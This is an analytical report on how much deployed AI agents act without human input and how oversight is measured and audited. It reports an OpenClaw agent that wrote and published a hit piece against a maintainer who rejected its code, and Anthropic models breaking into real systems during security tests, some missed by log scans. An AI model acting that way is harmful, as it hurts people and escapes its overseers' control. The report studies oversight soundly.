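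The study did not compare the agents with people doing the same tasks by hand or with a chatbot, so it cannot show how much work the agents saved. Two products also can't represent all 102, and both have probably changed since. OpenAI, for example, has merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent. Shome and colleagues propose that evaluators record how often users have to pause, correct or redirect an agent, how often it stalls, and how long users take to recover from its errors. A developer could collect much of this from its own logs, and customers would learn more about the agent's autonomy in use from these figures than from a description of its features.

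## How much do deployed agents do without a person?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published usage data from their coding agents, and researchers have surveyed or interviewed people who build and use agents in other industries. Most of the agents in these sources work for short stretches between human inputs. The main exceptions are agents run by a small group of heavy users, who give them much longer tasks and often run several at once.

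### Turns and interruptions in Claude Code

The most detailed study, which Anthropic published in February 2026, uses two kinds of record. For Claude Code, its own coding agent, Anthropic can follow a session from the first instruction to the last. It can also see the tool calls that customers' agents make through its API, the interface that connects their software to its models. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link them into sessions.

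Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suspects that it fell because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level, so the typical turn did not get longer.

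People who had used Claude Code more gave it more freedom. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some people may just have been changing the setting to suit their preferences. Selection could also explain part of the rise, because the heaviest users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

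Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users no longer approving each step, but watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and longer turns leave more time for an interruption. Some interruptions are also not supervision. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

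The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were requests for approval. Counting only user interruptions would therefore miss much of what people contribute.

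### Nearly a million tool calls

Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software. To cover a wider range of uses, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. It used its own model, Claude, to assess what safeguards were present and whether a person was involved, based on each call, the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point.

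By these judgements, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of calls, though this doesn't mean that somebody had to approve each call before it took effect. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

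The 73% share of calls with a human involved could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand, those that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes classified a call as involving a human when it did not. For example, a transcript may contain a message written by a person because the agent's job is to moderate that message. Such errors raise the share, while leaving out people who review the agent's work where Anthropic cannot see them lowers it.

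The two errors can offset each other. Suppose Claude marks 730 of 1,000 calls as involving a person, and one in ten of those marks is wrong. Then, as far as the transcripts show, 657 calls involved a person and 343 did not. If somebody later reviews a fifth of those 343 calls out of Anthropic's sight, that adds about 69 calls and brings the total to 726, close to the original 730. Under other assumptions, the share could be well above or below 73%. Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound on human involvement, but this holds only for involvement that leaves a trace in the transcript. One of its notes also gives 80% as the upper bound for direct human oversight, but 73% is the better ceiling because the 80% includes agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions.

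Anthropic could not separate real work from tests, which adds further uncertainty. Many automated tests run with no person present, which would lower the measured share of human involvement. Others include a simulated customer, whom the classifier might mistake for a real one. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls, such as data thefts, came from security tests. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place.

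The sample is measured in tool calls, so a coding session with 200 calls counts fifty times as much as a refund that takes four. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. The 0.8% figure is especially easy to misread as a share of jobs. If every job took 125 calls and only the last was irreversible, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible even though every job ended in an irreversible action.

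### What the builders of agents report

Tool calls show little about how companies design their agents, so some researchers have asked the people who build them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

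Of these agents, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the 68% is about 41 systems. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks, a course and industry events. They describe their results as qualitative evidence about practice rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

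The interviews help explain the low step counts. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each task alone but can't change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automated checks on the results. Teams said they limited their agents because reliability was their hardest problem.

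A step count can still mislead, because survey respondents may report four steps both for an agent that finishes its job alone in four steps and for one that must wait for a person after four. Survey answers also depend on what respondents know and how they understand the question. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, found that 32 of 33 respondents to one questionnaire said their agent could execute actions such as editing files or running commands. Their answers did not establish which of those actions needed approval, or how often a person intervened.

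### Healthcare agents and their advertising

Users of healthcare agents report very little of the autonomy that vendors promise. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, physicians, researchers and executives. They contrast marketing that presents agents as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning with the interviews, in which nearly every participant said that current systems need continuous human oversight, particularly for diagnosis. One called the systems "0% autonomous" and said a physician was always in the loop.

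Interviewees saw more success in paperwork, such as writing up consultations, billing and asking insurers for approval in advance. But one startup founder warned that putting AI-written notes straight into permanent records would eventually cause terrible mistakes. Interviewees attributed the limits to liability as much as to technology, since a surgeon remains responsible for the result whatever the software recommended.

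An agent can greatly reduce human work even when a person reviews every case. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implanted devices that send electrical pulses to the brain. It cut the clinician's time per patient by two-thirds, from 15 minutes to five, and the clinician still reviewed every patient's settings before they took effect.

The interviews are good evidence that vendors' claims exceeded actual use in the places the interviewees knew. They are weaker evidence for the paper's unqualified claim that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings, because 20 people can't know every hospital and the researchers did not examine any system's logs. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also write that agents operate with "decreasing autonomy in deployment", but interviews from one five-month period can't establish a trend.

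### One day at the shop, measured several ways

Suppose the online shop's refund agent handles 100 requests in a day, each in its own session. It settles 90 of them alone, making four tool calls in 20 seconds for each, and these claims average £20. The other ten are disputes that average £300. In each, a clerk works with the agent and steps in three times, which divides the session into four turns, each lasting five minutes and containing ten tool calls.

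| Measure | Result for the day |
|---|---|
| Median turn length | 20 seconds |
| Longest turn | 5 minutes |
| Most tool calls in a row without a person | 10 |
| Tool calls made in sessions with a clerk | 400 of 760 (53%) |
| Interventions per session | 0.3 |
| Requests settled with no person | 90% |
| Refunded money in cases with a clerk | £3,000 of £4,800 (63%) |

All of these figures are correct, so the vendor could advertise that its agent settles 90% of requests alone while the shop assures a regulator that a person takes part in most of the agent's activity. Turn length is the least informative figure here, because the shortest turns come from the cases with no human involved. Switching to a model that ran twice as fast would also halve the length of every turn without changing the clerk's workload.

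Elapsed time also includes a lot of waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an app over 14.6 hours. The model was active for only 26% of that time, or just under four hours. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a proposed score for companies' use of AI, avoids part of this problem by excluding idle time and counting active running time and the steps an agent takes without user intervention. It can also be hard to tell whether a person gave an approval. In Blahunka's set-up, a second agent acting as manager approved each plan, so a log that recorded only "approved" would make the night look more supervised than it was.

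Interventions per session are a closer measure of what most people mean by working alone, if the company explains what it counts as an intervention. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of a financial-software firm using its own agent platform, counted every time a person had to steer, correct or guide the work. Requests averaged 2.9 interventions, with a median of 2, so a minority of requests needed much more help than the rest. One of the firm's two codebases needed more rounds of work per request than the other (9.4 against 6.7) but slightly fewer interventions (2.6 against 3). This is another reason not to treat the length of a job as a measure of supervision.

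*MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials science, separates corrections that people make once and build into the system from help that every run requires. At the shop, a clerk might notice that the agent misreads the returns policy and add a line to its instructions. Counting that correction as recurring help would understate the agent's later autonomy. But a company could also use the distinction to overstate autonomy by labelling routine help as set-up, much as Presto left its off-site workers out of its "non-intervention" rate. An auditor could check whether the same correction recurs.

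*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests dividing the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions. If the shop treats each decision to pay as consequential and requires a clerk's signature on the ten disputes, its rate is 10%. This clearly improves on the share of tool calls, which counts looking up an order as much as sending money. However, somebody has to decide which decisions are consequential, and the rate leaves out help that people give voluntarily. None of these measures can detect rubber-stamping. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that rubber-stamping leaves an agent more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate.

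### Usage since early 2026

Later figures from the same two developers suggest that people now hand over larger jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it.

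These figures cover only interactive sessions and leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive use would include agents that start on a schedule or a trigger with nobody at the keyboard, so Claude Code use as a whole probably involves less human input on average than these figures suggest.

OpenAI's data come from Codex, its coding and office-work agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. A model made the estimates, which OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes as directional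 rather than exact. The estimates measure the size of the job requested, not whether the agent finished it or how much help it had.

Use inside OpenAI was much heavier than outside. In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of outside users never had two agents running at the same time, while 28.6% of users inside OpenAI ran five or more at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. Its staff know the tools well and face no limits on how much they use them.

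OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time may include waiting, and an hour of it may not produce the same output as an hour of a researcher's work, so the ratio does not show what share of the work agents did. The report's figure on human intervention is more useful for judging how much autonomy agents exercised. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, though OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

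Any such number goes out of date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that estimate on the value of the researchers' usage at API prices. The figures also come from companies that sell agents, and outsiders can't recompute them without the underlying records. Companies that use agents are better placed to check. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured the length of turns between human inputs using telemetry, the usage records that Claude Code can export, and combined those records with GitHub data. A business with the same records could calculate turn lengths and count interventions for its own staff, then compare the results with what the vendor promised.

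### Could models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concluded from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and it calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this being true, and its evidence is mixed.

Anthropic compared its 42-minute turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours. It acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable, because METR counts human time and Anthropic counts the agent's. That difference is large enough to remove most of the apparent gap. An agent ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, within a 42-minute turn. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which is too low for a shop to let an agent pay refunds alone.

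The longest turns grew steadily through several model releases, and Anthropic argues that they would have jumped with each release if capability alone set the limit. This is a fair argument, and the dip after mid-January supports it, since the models had not become less capable. But a steady rise could also come from users switching to new models gradually and taking a few weeks to discover what the models can do. In that case, people would be using new abilities about as fast as they learned of them, and little capability would go unused.

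Anthropic's internal data have a similar weakness. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models would produce both changes even if employees had always given the agent as much freedom as it could use.

Comparisons between people who use the same tool are more persuasive. In Anthropic's later data, an instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was still associated with 9% more actions. The contrast between OpenAI's staff and its customers is consistent with this pattern. The user and the workplace therefore account for much of the limit on what an agent does. But experts'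 sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often as novices' did, probably in part because experts gave clearer instructions and caught errors. A novice who gave the agent as much freedom as an expert does might just get more mistakes.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents because they could not make them reliable enough, so they would mostly reject the idea that they were holding back capable agents. Some found that a newer model broke a workflow that had been running well. The interviews date from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, but OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that agents still needed significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. In healthcare, agents may be capable of more autonomy than they are given, but that would not be a reason to remove the physician, because the law holds the physician responsible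 for errors, however rare.

An overhang seems likely in routine software work, where automated tests catch many mistakes before they matter, but it is unproven elsewhere. Usage data can't settle the question because they don't show what would have happened without the person. The shop could settle it with an experiment in which the agent handles 1,000 past disputes without the clerk's help, in a copy of the shop's systems that can't send money. A second clerk would then compare the agent's results with the original decisions, without knowing which were the agent's. If the agent did as well on 990 of them, the shop would still need to look closely at the other ten, because one wrong refund of £500 costs as much as ten of £50.

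## Can an outsider tell whether a person is steering an agent?

Anthropic and OpenAI could measure human involvement because they keep records of their agents' sessions. Most other people see only what an agent produces, such as a post, a code submission or a scientific result. This public evidence can sometimes show that a person was involved, but it rarely rules it out.

### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

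Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that gives each agent a lasting identity and a schedule. The owner writes a file describing the agent's personality, and Moltbook supplies another explaining how to use the site. The software activates the agent at intervals of four hours or more, and the agent reads the site and then posts, comments or does nothing.

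More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to invent a private language. Much of the press coverage treated this behavior as spontaneous.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) brings together many of the good reasons to doubt that the agents posting on Moltbook, a site for AI agents, were acting on their own. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that never appeared on the site.

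Even when an agent wrote a post, a reader might not be able to tell whether the owner dictated the content, told the agent to write something about consciousness, or gave it a mystical personality and left it alone. The topic could also have come from Moltbook, which gave every agent suggestions that included "start a discussion about AI/agent life".

### A test based on timing

Li tried to separate the cases by when agents posted, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over the site's first fourteen days. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person will prompt an agent at irregular times. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare agents that post hourly with agents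 that post daily.

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2, 7, 1, 12 | 5.05 | 4.80 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the gaps differ from their mean of 5.05 hours by 4.85, 1.95, 4.05 and 6.95 hours. The squares of these differences average about 23, and the square root of 23 is about 4.80. Dividing that by the mean gives 0.95.

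Li interpreted values below 0.5 as automatic scheduling, values above 1.0 as human influence, and anything in between as unclear. The first agent is clearly automatic, while the second looks erratic but falls in the unclear range. Because the second agent has so few gaps, its classification also depends on which formula is used. For small samples, statisticians often divide the sum of squares by one less than the number of gaps, which would raise its value to 1.10 and put it in the human group. Li required at least five posts, or four gaps, so the choice of formula could affect how the least active agents in the study were classified.

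Only 9,838 agents had posted five times or more. Of these, 15.3% (1,510 agents) appeared automatic, 54.8% appeared human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The test could not classify the other 82% of agents, so those that appeared automatic made up less than 3% of all agents in the data.

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. The consciousness posts, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the unclear range. But such posts became about one-seventh as common after a shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents, which Li takes as a sign that the posts depended on people. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, and the evidence on the secret language was mixed.

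Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral stories, and stresses that none began with a clearly automatic account. That second point is weaker evidence than it sounds, because timing could classify the first account for only four of the six themes. If those four had been drawn at random from the classifiable accounts, there would be about a 51% chance that none was automatic.

### How the timing test can mislead

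Regular timing is evidence that software triggered the posts, but it doesn't show who wrote the instructions. An owner who wants to promote a cryptocurrency can put the sales pitch in the agent's personality file once and let the agent post every four hours. The intervals between posts would have a coefficient of variation close to zero, even though every post carried out the owner's plan.

The largest operation in Li's data had this machine-like timing. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one person running scripts, so here precise timing was a sign of human control. The main test did not classify these comments as autonomous, because it used only posts.

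Irregular timing can be equally misleading, because many agents respond to events instead of following a schedule. If events arrive at random but at a steady average rate, an agent that responds to each one will have a coefficient of about 1, which is Li's threshold for human influence. Events that come in bursts will push it higher. The online shop's refund agent acts whenever a customer writes, so the test could wrongly suggest human influence even if no clerk is involved.

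A scheduled agent can also look irregular if it sometimes wakes and doesn't post. If it posts on a random half of its wake-ups, its coefficient will be about 0.71, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to get below 0.5. Outages have an even larger effect. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours has a coefficient of about 1.9, so anyone using the test needs to leave out known outages.

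Li's main evidence that the test works comes from the shutdown. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security breach, reset every agent's access key, and returned on 3 February. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-operated agents came back first.

This evidence has several problems. Elsewhere the paper states the opposite, that scheduled agents resumed before human operators returned, citing a high share of automatic accounts in the days after the restart. It also puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although the times it gives are about 68 hours apart. More importantly, owners had to reconnect their agents themselves, so an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner can still run an agent entirely on a schedule.

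The other signals Li tried, promotional language and characteristics of owners' Twitter accounts, had no significant association with timing. Li argues that they capture different aspects of human influence. That may be true, but the timing test still lacks independent support. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts whose authorship was already known. Researchers could create some by running their own agents and prompting half of them by hand, then count how often the test was wrong. Until somebody does this, the test is better suited to choosing accounts to investigate than to estimating how many agents act alone.

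### When the operator comes forward

The person behind an agent can also describe what they did. In February 2026, a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which Shambaugh explained that matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code and to show that they understood the changes.

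A post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping then appeared on the agent's website. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and built a story about hypocrisy. At that point, nobody had claimed responsibility for the agent.

In a follow-up reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that an agent of unknown ownership "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed crustacean emoji on the account's profile, a common sign of OpenClaw. The emoji suggested which software the account used, but a person can tell an OpenClaw agent what to write. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more cautious, referring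 to an "alleged AI agent" and noting how much human activity on Moltbook had passed for AI behaviour.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the set-up as minimally supervised, with scheduled runs. The operator apologised to Shambaugh but denied commissioning the post or reading it before it went online.

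If the account is genuine, a person set the agent up, chose its purpose and left it running with little supervision. These admissions are fairly credible because they make the operator look careless. The denial is much less credible, because it reduces the operator's blame and nobody can question an anonymous person about it. Switching between providers also makes it unlikely that any single AI company holds a complete record of the agent's work.

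The denial is also narrow, because an operator who had written standing instructions to fight every rejection could truthfully say that they never commissioned this post. Timing wouldn't help, because scheduled runs look regular under any instructions. Logs from the virtual machine would be stronger evidence, especially with attestation of which software ran.

### Claims of autonomous research

Developers of research agents usually publish more than anonymous operators do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what outsiders could check about 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process, mostly in computing. The developers of 20 had released the code, but only nine had released execution traces (step-by-step records of what the system did) or random seeds (the starting numbers needed to repeat a run exactly). Nine reported a method for checking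 whether their results were new.

At least 21 of the 24 systems involved people at some point. They might choose the topic, supply a template or an earlier paper to build on, or approve individual steps. People can also contribute after the agent has finished. A team that runs an agent a hundred times and publishes the best result has done some of the scientific judging. For 16 systems, the developers disclosed how they had selected results.

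Nine systems ran closed loops, in which the result of one experiment determines what the system does next. Ding and colleagues asked whether anything outside the system, such as a physical measurement, checked each result before it shaped the next step. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system that predates agents built on language models, met this standard. Seven others relied on signals such as benchmark scores or an automated reviewer's verdict, and the ninth system's developers claimed a closed loop but published no evidence of how it worked. ChatBattery, a system for battery research, did not qualify because laboratory work tested only its final candidate.

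An outside check on results doesn't show how much people contributed. For example, proof-checking software can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid without showing whether a person suggested the main idea. Ding and colleagues list human involvement in CAMEO's choice of topic and in its individual steps. LLM-AutoSciLab had no disclosed point where people stepped in after someone started it, but its loop had no outside check.

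The survey's ratings also show how hard it is to judge autonomy from a short description. One researcher rated the systems after reading the full papers. A second rated ten of them from their abstracts alone, and the two agreed on the autonomy level of only five. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the levels as rough labels. They also did not test whether the released code runs.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

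In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and DNA repeats resembling those of CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technology.

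*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team gave Claude one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around a reverse transcriptase. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input, creating new tasks as they went, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed repeats "by eye" while reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

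If this account is accurate, nobody steered the agents during the search. People contributed before and after it, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares Anthropic's descriptions of their part, which do not quite agree. Anthropic's announcement limited the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work", but its technical report describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis" and Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

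Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the word "autonomous". Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing its findings, and had used Claude in the work. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

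Mestre argued in an interview with Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*), that Anthropic had given Claude a narrow problem and data that experts had already processed. Mestre would call the result AI-assisted research even if Claude had reached it independently of the Copenhagen work.

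Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Outsiders can search the literature to check the last claim, but they can't check the first two. The overlap with Mestre's work is weak evidence of copying or hidden guidance, because two teams studying the same viruses can notice the same repeats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If so, independent rediscovery is more plausible and the finding is less new.

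Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a discovery, and a complete record of the search would not settle that. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, some biologists think finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic does not yet know what this genetic system does.

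It would help with Mestre's objection about guidance, which depends largely on the brief. "One prompt" can contain a lot of human direction. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes separate work on designing proteins as needing minimal human involvement beyond the initial prompt. That prompt was roughly 16,000 words long, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. At 500 words a page, that is more than 30 pages.

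For the enzyme search, the most useful evidence would be the full brief, an account of how people prepared the database, all 19 reports, and the number of earlier searches that found nothing. Outsiders could then repeat the search several times using a model trained before the announcement, without web access. If the agents usually found the system again, the brief and the data would be enough to explain the result without later steering. Repeating the search with a much broader brief would test how much the scientists had contributed by choosing where to look.

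## What can an auditor establish from code, settings and logs?

An auditor given access by the company can examine an agent's code, settings and logs as well as its posts and results. The code and settings of the harness determine when the agent has to wait for a person, and the logs should show what it did. The auditor can use them to check many claims that outsiders have to take on trust, provided the company runs the code it handed over and keeps complete and accurate logs.

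### Scoring a harness without running it

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by reading the code of its harness. Nobody has to run the agent, so the method is practical for large numbers of agents and no agent can do damage during a test. The inspector scores five attributes. Two of them, actions and environment, concern the agent's impact, or what it could affect, and the other three concern oversight.

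| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Container with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host computer | Open access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | Flexible, with no maximum |
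| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A container is a closed-off software environment that keeps a program from altering the computer it runs on.

Cihon and colleagues tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which a few settings determine most of the scores. The `human_input_mode` setting controls human involvement. ALWAYS makes the agent ask for input after every step, TERMINATE makes it ask only about stopping, and NEVER lets it run without asking. Even with ALWAYS, the agent may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply to use when nobody answers.

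Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight got the highest autonomy score for actions, and seven got it for human involvement. The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that AutoGen's settings do not show.

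A single score can also hide how a system divides work among its sub-agents. Dream Team and GraphRAG, two of the applications, each had one sub-agent that consulted a person and others that did not. Under the scoring rules, such a mixture should get a middle score for human involvement, but the published results put Dream Team at the highest autonomy on that measure and GraphRAG at the lowest. An auditor would need to know which sub-agent takes the consequential actions. Cihon and colleagues raise the related question of whether an agent that needs approval only after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

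### One setting changed after the audit

Suppose the online shop built its refund agent on AutoGen, and an auditor inspects the code. The next day, the manager gets tired of the queue and changes one word in a setting.

| Attribute | What the auditor finds on Monday | Monday's score | Tuesday's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Three preset tools: look up an order, pay a refund, send an email | Middle | Middle |
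| Environment | Container that can reach only the shop's own systems | Lower | Lower |
| Orchestration | At most 12 rounds per request | Middle | Middle |
| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` is ALWAYS on Monday and NEVER on Tuesday | Lower | Higher |
| Observability | Logs, but no dashboard for the clerk | Middle | Middle |

The agent now pays refunds without asking anyone. Monday's score was correct, but a customer who reads it on Wednesday will be misled.

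Other changes would matter but not affect any score. If the manager raised the payment limit from £500 to £5,000, the agent would still have the same three preset tools and still score "middle" for actions. The method distinguishes only broad kinds of access, so an auditor has to assess the amounts at stake separately.

The setting may not be in the code, because many companies keep such choices in a database or on an administrator's page, where they can change them without editing the program. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to record the configuration in force while the agent runs, including which rules and safeguards it has loaded. The paper points out that a software package can load a reduced set of rules while keeping the same name and version number. For the shop, this would mean logging every change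 of setting, with the time and the person who made it.

### What a useful log holds, and how it can mislead

AutoGen's logging feature records each time the software calls an agent, with the input, output, time, cost and identifiers. A developer can use these records to find faults, but an auditor who wants to measure exercised autonomy needs more. For the refund agent, the log should also show whether a customer, a clerk or a timer started the session, and which model and settings were in use. For each approval, it should show which clerk gave it, what was on the screen and how long the clerk took. A case number should link the refund to any later correction by staff. With these entries, an auditor could recompute the share of requests that no person worked on.

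A company can miss incidents in its own logs even when it is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and identified three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed and that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but a transcript with none of those signs would not have been reviewed.

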